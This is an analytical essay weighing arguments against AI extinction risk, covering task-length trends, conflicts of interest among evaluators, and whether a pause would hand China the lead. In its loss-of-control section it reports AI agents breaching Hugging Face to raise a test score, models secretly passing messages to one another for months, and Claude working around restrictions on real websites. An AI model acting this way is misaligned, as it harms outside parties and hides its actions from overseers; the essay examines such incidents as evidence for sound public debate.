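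The length of tasks is better evidence of acceleration. The rise from four minutes to 12 hours that Favaro and Clark reported is a 180-fold increase, or about seven and a half doublings, in roughly two years. That is a doubling every three to four months. It also means that models passed the eight-hour mark, Redwood's example of very fast progress, within about ten months of Sacks's post. Anyone who had expected this in mid-2025 was wrong, but the comfort people took from the missed date did not last long.

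Hammond pointed out that METR could no longer measure how long models can work on their own beyond about 13 hours. This makes later claims about the trend harder to check in either direction. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks with clear criteria for success, and a model that finishes only half of them would be far too unreliable for a company that wants to leave its AI research to AI.

Hammond went further and fitted a straight line to the release dates of new models. The line implied a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. A month before then, companies were still releasing models weeks or months apart, so the extrapolation looks wrong, at least for models that the public can see. Hammond had said he suspected new models would be private by default by then. That caveat makes his forecast hard to test, so it isn't worth much, and Sacks could fairly list it with the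 failed predictions of 2025.

Sacks's description of heavily prompted models has held up worst in mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major open problems. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project found in a November post that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

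So for this kind of work, people no longer have to prompt the model repeatedly, and in many cases a program can check the results. Mathematicians had not solved these problems, so a success rate of around 9 percent is better than it may look. People still chose the problems, however, and mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a proof is either valid or not and a model can practice against a checker without waiting for real-world results. Hammond expects the same in other fields where answers are easy to verify, and describes the result as a "spikey" superintelligence, far above humans in some areas and not in others. This is a kind of specialization, but not the kind Sacks had in mind, because the leading companies' models are all strong in the same areas.

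In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about the pace of AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached 100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that the best model would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. By September models had reached 94 percent. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic but came closer than the skeptics.

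Todd's results count against anyone who took GPT-5 as a sign that AI was slowing down. They don't quite refute Sacks, who wrote in the same post that models were improving strongly. He predicted that the progress would not take the form of one runaway model, and so far it hasn't. Todd also didn't score anyone on whether AI would escape human control. The people who best predicted revenue and test scores may be no better than others at predicting extinction, for which there is no track record.

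His results are some evidence about whom to believe about the next few years. Mowshowitz observed in August 2026 that many people at the major labs expected things to escalate even faster, while almost nobody else expected AI to transform the economy beyond recognition within five years. Judging by recent results, progress would be closer to what the labs expect, perhaps a little slower. But forecasting 18 months of progress along an existing trend is much easier than forecasting what happens when AI systems run their own research, and doing well at the first is only modest evidence of skill at the second.

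### Signs of losing control

A model can be extremely capable and still do exactly what people want. Its makers would lose control in a way that threatens everybody only if they built a system that pursues something they didn't intend, failed to notice or stop it in time, and let it become able to keep itself going without them. Results in mathematics and coding are almost no evidence of whether a system will pursue something unintended. They matter because a more capable system will be harder to stop if it does go wrong.

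The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is much more relevant. Mowshowitz added that OpenAI had for months been training models that could leave one another messages on what amounted to a shared board, and that the company discovered this only when it investigated the hack. That may be more worrying than the breach itself. Axios reported that Altman called the hack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

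Sacks's remark that models are at zero when it comes to setting their own objective was strictly true in the breach. OpenAI gave the models their objective, a good score on a cybersecurity test, and they did not invent another. The trouble came from the steps they chose to reach it. The remark therefore misses most of what people mean when they worry about misalignment, because a machine can choose such steps without any goals of its own.

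Anthropic reported milder incidents in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and in the company's own work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

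Sacks does not appear to have explained how he interprets either event, but he still called the alarm a panic on CBS News after the breach. There is a reasonable case for that view, though he hasn't made it in detail. The damage was small, and neither company described a model that resisted being switched off or survived on its own outside the company's reach. In both cases people found the problem, stopped it and changed their procedures, which is how engineers have made most dangerous technologies safer. A gradual take-off with frequent small failures gives them more chances to do this than a sudden one would.

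Other people who take AI risk seriously have also rejected predictions of imminent extinction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026) that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks, and that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse. Sharp, in *Some of All Fears* (2026), called anxiety about AI rational but described the public conversation in the ten days after Coxon's resignation as absurd and irresponsible. He was also unimpressed by a viral retelling of the OpenAI breach, which he compared to science fiction.

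However, the small damage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the harm a misbehaving system does depends on its abilities, and more capable systems will soon follow. The little harm done by a model that can break into two companies is reassuring about models of that strength. OpenAI's failure to notice the messages for months is less reassuring, since the companies plan to have AI do much more of their work with fewer people checking each step, and a more capable system will presumably be better at avoiding notice. Sacks's case would be stronger with evidence that the companies' ability to detect misbehavior is improving faster than their models' capabilities.

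People who have followed these events closely still disagree widely about the risk. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at about 40 percent, but warned that the number was very approximate and changed from day to day. Marcus thinks that nobody needs to worry about extinction by 2030. Both could be right, since Thomas gave no date, but the breach can hardly explain such different views, which are mainly about systems that don't exist yet. Mowshowitz, whose own view is much closer to Thomas's, nevertheless wrote in August 2026 that he did not think a full pause was warranted at that time, and that this "could quickly change".

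## Whether the warnings come from people who profit by them

Much of the dispute about extinction concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so most people have to rely on experts. Sacks's second premise is that many of those experts, and the companies and donors behind them, benefit from alarm. He first accused Anthropic of this, then a group of donors, and most recently METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete.

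### From one company to a network

On 14 October 2025, Sacks replied on X to a post by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

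Anthropic had given Sacks some grounds for suspicion. According to The Decoder, it was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to disclose more about their work and protects whistleblowers. It also spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly triple what it spent the previous quarter. But Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*, which gives the $910,000 figure, adds that OpenAI spent more on lobbying in 2024 than Anthropic had so far in 2025. Gizmodo found little evidence that Anthropic had single-handedly caused states to regulate AI.

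Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard and had backed SB 53 only because Congress was so slow. He also argued for simple rules with thresholds that protect startups. If the thresholds work, this is a good answer to Sacks, because rules that spare small firms would do little to drive them out of business.

In November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt traces much of the groups' money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The donors include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz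 and Jaan Tallinn of Skype, who have both also invested in Anthropic. She estimates that the donors have spent more than a billion dollars in total.

The donors do exist. Open Philanthropy, the Moskovitz-backed organization that Weiss-Blatt calls by far the largest of them, told Fortune that it supports work on AI risks. But Sacks was misleading when he called the whole billion dollars "propaganda money", because it includes money for studying and reducing the risk as well as for talking about it. Some of Open Philanthropy's grants, for example, paid for technical research.

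As evidence that the money had changed people's minds, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the poll to show much about the donors' influence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. He gave no figures, but if he is right, a campaign to make Americans fear extinction has mostly failed.

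In his essay, Amodei had suggested METR as one of the outside evaluators that AI companies should let in. Sacks replied in September 2026 that METR was not independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He added that if the labs insisted on their own regulatory framework, it would show that the essay was another attempt at regulatory capture.

### A prosecution written by Claude

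The conservative columnist Erick Erickson collected the evidence for Sacks's charge in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). At the end he disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's own model, had written nearly all of the column after he asked it to connect the evidence. Claude's authorship adds little support to the charge, because a chatbot asked to find connections will probably produce them whether or not they are real. Several of the column's details are also wrong or doubtful.

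The column says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but the company's 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as one of several participants. It says Moskovitz has spent more than a billion dollars on AI safety advocacy, but the similar figure from Weiss-Blatt covers several donors and includes research. It dates Sacks's answer to Amodei to a Friday, but the essay came out on a Saturday and Sacks had replied by Sunday. It ends by saying Anthropic "hired" METR, the evaluator, but METR takes no payment from AI companies.

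Given these mistakes, the column's other figures need a better source before anyone repeats them. One is that 76 percent of sampled accounts that reposted Jacob Coxon's resignation were foreign. Even if this is correct, it means little on a platform with users worldwide.

The column's more interesting claims are about Coxon's connections. It says that he took a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022, that the first three accounts to spread his post belong to people whose groups receive money through Tallinn's giving, and that The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before he posted. If all of this is true, Coxon planned his publicity and had sympathetic people ready to help. That would justify Sacks's word "orchestrated" in a weak sense, but it would not show that Anthropic was involved. It is hard to see why a company preparing to sell shares would want a former employee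 to accuse it of gambling with people's lives.

### Gaining from a warning, believing it and being right

The charge combines three claims: that the people giving the warnings gain from them, that they don't believe what they say, and that what they say is false. A company that sells flood insurance gains when people fear floods, but neither its profits nor its salespeople's sincerity affects how high the river will rise. Even if Sacks proved that Anthropic profits from fear and that Amodei is lying, the chance of extinction would be the same.

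A proven interest does justify giving less weight to someone's word. Suppose you think a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, and a neutral expert would warn you 80 percent of the time if it were real and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. A warning should raise your estimate to about 31 percent. If the expert had a financial interest and those rates were 90 and 60 percent, the same warning should raise it only to about 14 percent. The numbers are invented to illustrate how an interest makes a warning less informative without turning it into evidence of safety. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the expert were more likely to give it when there was no danger.

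Readers don't need to discount evidence this way when other people can check it, as with the Hugging Face break-in. Many important facts about AI are harder to judge because only the company involved can see them. For example, outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for how much of its code Claude writes.

Weiss-Blatt's research is more useful here than Sacks's accusation of a plot. If the same few donors pay for dozens of organizations, and choose people who already agree with them, those organizations' warnings should not be counted as dozens of independent opinions. Even if the people giving the warnings are completely sincere, the public would overestimate how many experts had reached the same conclusion on their own.

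### Whether they believe it

In May 2025 Sacks himself thought that the people at Anthropic believed their warnings. The evidence since then mostly supports him.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has long taken AI risk seriously, argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that Amodei's fears are older than his financial interest. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a debate on the dangers of superintelligence that fills a 62-page transcript. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety. His 2026 call for pacing is a version of the same idea.

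Alexander also lists people who gave up money or position. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, a refusal that could have cost him two million dollars in shares. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and put the chance of disaster at between 10 and 50 percent. Bengio became an activist the same year. LeCun says he isn't worried and runs an AI company worth three billion dollars. Alexander overstates a little when he writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio had ties to a major AI company, since Hinton had just left Google. Some people who leave AI companies also join nonprofits funded by the donors Weiss-Blatt describes, so not all of them are outside that network.

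In October 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's record to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who thinks the company does too little about safety and had asked what it really was. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei listed things that had cost the company money, including its strict filters against biological weapons, the delayed release of Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Amodei conceded that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each item, and Mowshowitz thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases. The list is therefore better evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices than that it makes them purely for safety.

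An item on Calvin's list may be the best evidence against deliberate fear-mongering. After incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, Anthropic told Congress that the cause was best understood as a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a position it later retreated from. A company that wanted to frighten legislators would hardly have given them such a reassuring explanation. Anthropic seems to have played the danger down for commercial reasons.

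### Researchers who own no part of an AI company

Another way to test the charge is to ask people who would not profit. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, which also ran the 2022 survey. They questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

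This is strong evidence that the worry did not originate in AI companies' marketing departments, but weaker evidence about the size of the risk. The question combines extinction with a permanent loss of human power, which people might survive, and the wording Alexander quotes sets no deadline. Someone could answer 10 percent and still agree with Sacks that neither is imminent. The inconsistent answers in the 2022 survey are also a reason not to treat these percentages as careful measurements.

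The response rate matters too, and Alexander doesn't give it with the results. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 15 percent of those invited took part. If the rate was similar in 2024, and if everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered below 10 percent, the true share of worried researchers would be about 8 percent instead of over half. That is very unlikely, because people ignore surveys for many reasons. But researchers who think about AI risk are probably more willing to answer questions about it, so the true share may well be lower than the published one.

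Sacks's supporters could add that Open Philanthropy has funded AI Impacts. That is a reason to look carefully at how the survey questions were worded and who was invited to answer them, but a donor can't easily make hundreds of academics say they are worried.

### What Anthropic gains

Anthropic has an enormous amount of money at stake. It went public on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever, and ended the first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Many of the people who speak for the company own shares in it.

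It is less clear that frightening people makes those shares more valuable. Warnings may persuade customers that Claude is powerful and lead to rules that competitors find harder to follow. But they may also lead to rules that delay Anthropic's own products, and according to Erickson's column, the company was expected to list public backlash against AI as a risk to investors. Sacks would need to show that the gains outweigh the losses, and he doesn't appear to have tried.

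The day before Anthropic's IPO, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The organizers accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The center is one of the best-known organizations warning of extinction, and it has received money from Open Philanthropy. If the donors' network existed to enrich Anthropic, a group it funded would be very unlikely to attack the company just before its IPO. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they may not all expect extinction, but the statement is good evidence that people who do expect it are not all serving Anthropic's interests.

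The best evidence for Sacks is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main provisions. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than a billion dollars of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

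Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm to the developer, but the bill did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim did think the draft was better than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

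An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft bill as "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

The draft shows that Anthropic protects its own interests when it writes rules for itself. In that sense Sacks was right about regulatory capture. But his theory was that Anthropic wanted heavy rules to keep startups out, and cheap audits by self-certified evaluators would do little to stop them. The draft protects Anthropic mainly from the government. Hashim thinks the company wrote it that way because the executive branch had already targeted it.

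The bill is also awkward for Sacks because it would override SB 53, the kind of state law he had accused Anthropic of promoting, and replace it with a single federal framework, which he wants. It is a much bigger problem for anyone who assumed that a company that feared catastrophe would ask for strong laws. A requirement that danger be imminent makes little sense to someone who expects AI systems to hide what they are doing until it is too late.

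### How independent METR is

Sacks did not set out his case against METR in detail, but others have. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR and Anthropic are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy funded. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

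Sacks's word "intertwined" is fair, and some of the money is also hard to trace. Gyges reports that METR received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, which had received money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Gyges suspects that everyone knew where the money would end up, but admits having no proof. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and that it can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept extensive free use of the companies' models. Its donors have also acted on recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Tallinn's giving.

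Joe Bak-Coleman, who dismisses claims that AI will destroy humanity as the work of cranks, finds the same pattern across a dozen evaluation groups in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that fund the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he examines the evaluators' shared checklist for conflicts of interest. It covers current employment at the company being evaluated, but not recent jobs or pending offers. METR could therefore truthfully answer "No" even though one person who worked on its assessment of Anthropic before the flotation was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks in its report, but the checklist is still a weak standard compared with that of a scientific journal such as *PNAS*, which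 covers competing interests from the previous four years.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A month earlier, however, it had agreed to pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

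The first large test of the arrangement had mixed results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's own work caused most of the speed-up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked why, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the information could help other developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

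METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, even though the company can end its access. In May, METR (2026) said that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. These disagreements do not settle whether METR would go as far as telling Anthropic to stop.

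If METR's friendships and funding bias it, the direction of the bias matters. Gyges and Bak-Coleman mainly fear that METR will be too kind to Anthropic, which would mean the danger is greater than its reports suggest. Sacks's case requires a bias toward alarm. That is possible, because METR's staff and donors tend to take loss of control seriously and the organization exists to study it, but closeness to Anthropic is not evidence of a bias in that direction. The ties are a good argument for publicly funded evaluators with stricter conflict rules, but they give little reason to think that the risk is small.

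### The same test applied to Sacks

Sacks has financial interests of his own. His firm, Craft Ventures, invests in technology startups, many of which gain from light regulation and fast progress in AI. In July 2025, while he was AI czar, Craft led or joined a $22 million funding round for Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors. According to Gizmodo, Vultron's announcement mentioned that the White House's AI adviser had co-founded Craft. Sacks and Craft have said they sold large parts of their AI and crypto holdings. In November 2025, The New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He replied on X that the newspaper had strung together anecdotes that did not support its headline, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the government's ethics rules.

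An official can follow the ethics rules and still have a financial interest. A government ethics office decides which holdings he must sell, but it doesn't assess whether the rest affect his views on extinction. Sacks's investments are spread across many companies, so he has less at stake in any one of them than Amodei has in Anthropic, but nearly all of those companies would suffer if governments stopped AI development.

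Gizmodo concluded that Sacks's complaints about regulatory capture should "ring entirely hollow" because he benefits from it himself. This repeats Sacks's own mistake of dismissing a claim because the speaker stands to gain, since Anthropic's draft bill is just as self-serving no matter who points it out. Sacks's investments are a reason to discount his word when he tells CBS News that people are panicking, as Amodei's shares are when he warns of disaster. But anyone could look up the scores behind Sacks's observation that the leading models performed similarly in August 2025, so his investments are no reason to discount it.

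## Whether a pause would hand the lead to China

Sacks argues that China would not stop if the United States did, so an American pause would mostly change which country is ahead. He has also used this argument against measures much smaller than a pause. Bove reports that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that 1,200 different state AI laws could lose America the race. He also feared a "fit of pessimism", which included Senator Bernie Sanders's call to stop building data centers.

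Sacks had a better example six months later, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). Sacks wrote on X the next day that this was "concerning", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. For the first time, a Chinese model led a ranking of how well models build the visible part of websites and apps, while America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race", he wrote, because other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down".

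K3 is good evidence that a Chinese company can get close to the frontier quickly, but it does little to show that regulation was the reason, since the approval rules Sacks complained about were still only proposals. Others drew different lessons from it. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy, and Gary Marcus questioned why American companies were spending about a trillion dollars when Chinese ones spent so much less (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*).

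Michael Kratsios, who co-chairs the president's science council with Sacks, accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips in violation of export controls. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed this accusation by late July. According to The Decoder, Kratsios also said Moonshot had "distilled" Anthropic's models, that is, trained its own model on their answers. If Kratsios is right, K3 is mainly an argument for guarding American chips and models more closely.

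### Why open weights matter

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of these things to the copies other people have made, and neither can a government. Congress could ban American companies from using K3, but developers everywhere else would keep using it. K3 is so large that running it takes at least a server full of data-center chips, but many companies and governments have those.

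In tests by the British and American governments, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI has warned that capable open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". This supports Sacks's case against an approval regime meant to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, because a criminal who can't get the American model can download a Chinese one some months later. But the delay gives defenders time to fix their software, and they can use open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in its defense.

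However, open weights also make a Chinese lead less alarming. If the best model were Chinese and open, American companies could download it the day it came out. Beijing might stop allowing open releases once Chinese models were ahead. According to ifeng's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI was surprised that Beijing still allowed them, given the risks.

### How far behind China is

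In June 2026 Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, a fair summary of the estimates at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had been four to 14 months behind since 2023, and seven on average. In April the American government's testing center had estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind. The British institute put the gap between open models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for open models in the first part of 2026.

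Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) prematurely declared the lead gone after Moonshot released K3. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot also chose which benchmarks to publish.

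The gap was much larger in the government's hacking tests. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, which used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control in about 20 cases and K3 in none. These results are preliminary and cover only one field, but hacking is where AI has so far caused the most alarm.

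Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which in April put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3 percent in October and calls that the lowest on record, although Stanford's April figure was lower. These percentages are of little use in judging a pause, because a 3 percent gap could take a month or two years to close, depending on how hard the last few points are.

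The trend may have reversed by late November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Most of these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. The American labs have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead is probably larger.

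### What a pause would do to the lead

All these figures describe the gap while both countries go as fast as they can. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that the gap that matters for pacing is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and ones that come from America through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. If American labs stopped producing better models, Chinese labs would have nothing better to distill, and they might slow down too.

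The table shows how much this could matter. It assumes that the United States has a seven-month lead and stops completely, while China continues at full, half or a quarter of its usual speed. These speeds are invented, because nobody has a good estimate of how fast China would continue.

| Length of the American pause | China at full speed | China at half speed | China at quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
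| 6 months | US 1 month ahead | US 4 months ahead | US 5.5 months ahead |
| 12 months | China 5 months ahead | US 1 month ahead | US 4 months ahead |
| 24 months | China 17 months ahead | China 5 months ahead | US 1 month ahead |

Sacks is clearly right that a long pause by America alone would hand China the lead, because after two years China would still be behind only if it depended heavily on American AI progress. It is less clear that a short pause would do so. At worst, the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 would use up most of a seven-month lead, and tilmanr and Schaeffer want American labs to pace themselves even without a deal with China. They single out distillation as the leak to fix, because it probably contributes a lot and seems possible to stop.

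But few people who want a full pause want America to stop alone. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing an agreement with China and the other keeps replying that America can't stop unilaterally. It is unfair to the more thoughtful opponents of a pause, and some campaigners do think an American pause would be better than none. Still, Alexander is right that "China would race ahead" doesn't rebut a proposal under which China would also stop.

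Under a conditional pause, unlike a unilateral one, the United States would stop only if China did and would start again if China started. Each government would rely on its own intelligence services to monitor the other. To rebut this proposal, Sacks needs to show that China would either refuse it or cheat undetected for long enough to matter. If China refused, there would be no pause, and the United States would have lost only some diplomatic effort.

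In a jointly verified pause, the United States and China would also accept inspections or technical monitoring. Sacks would have to argue that China would refuse the checks or that they wouldn't work. Both objections are reasonable, but they concern diplomacy and engineering, and a Chinese model's good test scores are hardly evidence for either.

### The treaty that Sanders wants

Sacks's argument is weakest against a pause that China also agrees to, which Sanders called for in September 2026. Sanders (2026) wrote that Trump must negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to establish "a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on super intelligence". He compared the treaty to the nuclear arms agreement between Reagan and Gorbachev, as Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) also reported.

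In a post about the Ingraham interview, SmokingJoe summarizes Sacks as recently arguing that labs can slow down without "global pacts that China is unlikely to join". The wording is SmokingJoe's, but Sacks's case against the treaty depends on a similar premise. He does not appear to have explained in detail why China would refuse.

His usual objection applies better to a bill that Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar the same month. It would ban superintelligence in the United States, with up to 20 years in prison for violations, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. An American ban does not bind a Chinese lab. But the United States would give up little by banning superintelligence while nobody is close to building it, so Congress could pass the bill first and seek China's agreement afterwards.

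China's statements suggest it is willing to talk about AI risk, but they don't show whether it would agree to a pause. It signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which warned that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in July 2025 China proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. None of these steps commits China to stop training AI models.

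The Trump administration evidently thinks some agreement with China is possible. According to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that the United States would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. Bessent sounds as impatient with alarm about AI as Sacks is, which makes his proposal more telling. But a warning system is far easier to agree on than a pause, because neither side has to give anything up.

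China's incentives are mixed. It is behind, so it would gain from stopping a rival that might otherwise pull away for good. But a treaty that froze both sides would also preserve America's lead, and Beijing might see it as a trap. Washington has the opposite worry, because a pause that covered training but not chip factories would give China time to catch up in chipmaking, its weakest area. Negotiators would therefore have to decide what to do about chips as well as models, which makes an agreement harder to reach. Amodei, whose plan included agreements with authoritarian governments, called China the plan's "toughest dilemma".

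### Whether anyone could check

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialized chips and hundreds of megawatts of power, so a country would struggle to hide the largest data centers from satellites. It is much harder to know what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. A pause would forbid the training but presumably still allow companies to serve customers. Inspectors under Reagan and Gorbachev's missile treaty had an easier job because they were counting missiles, which have only one use.

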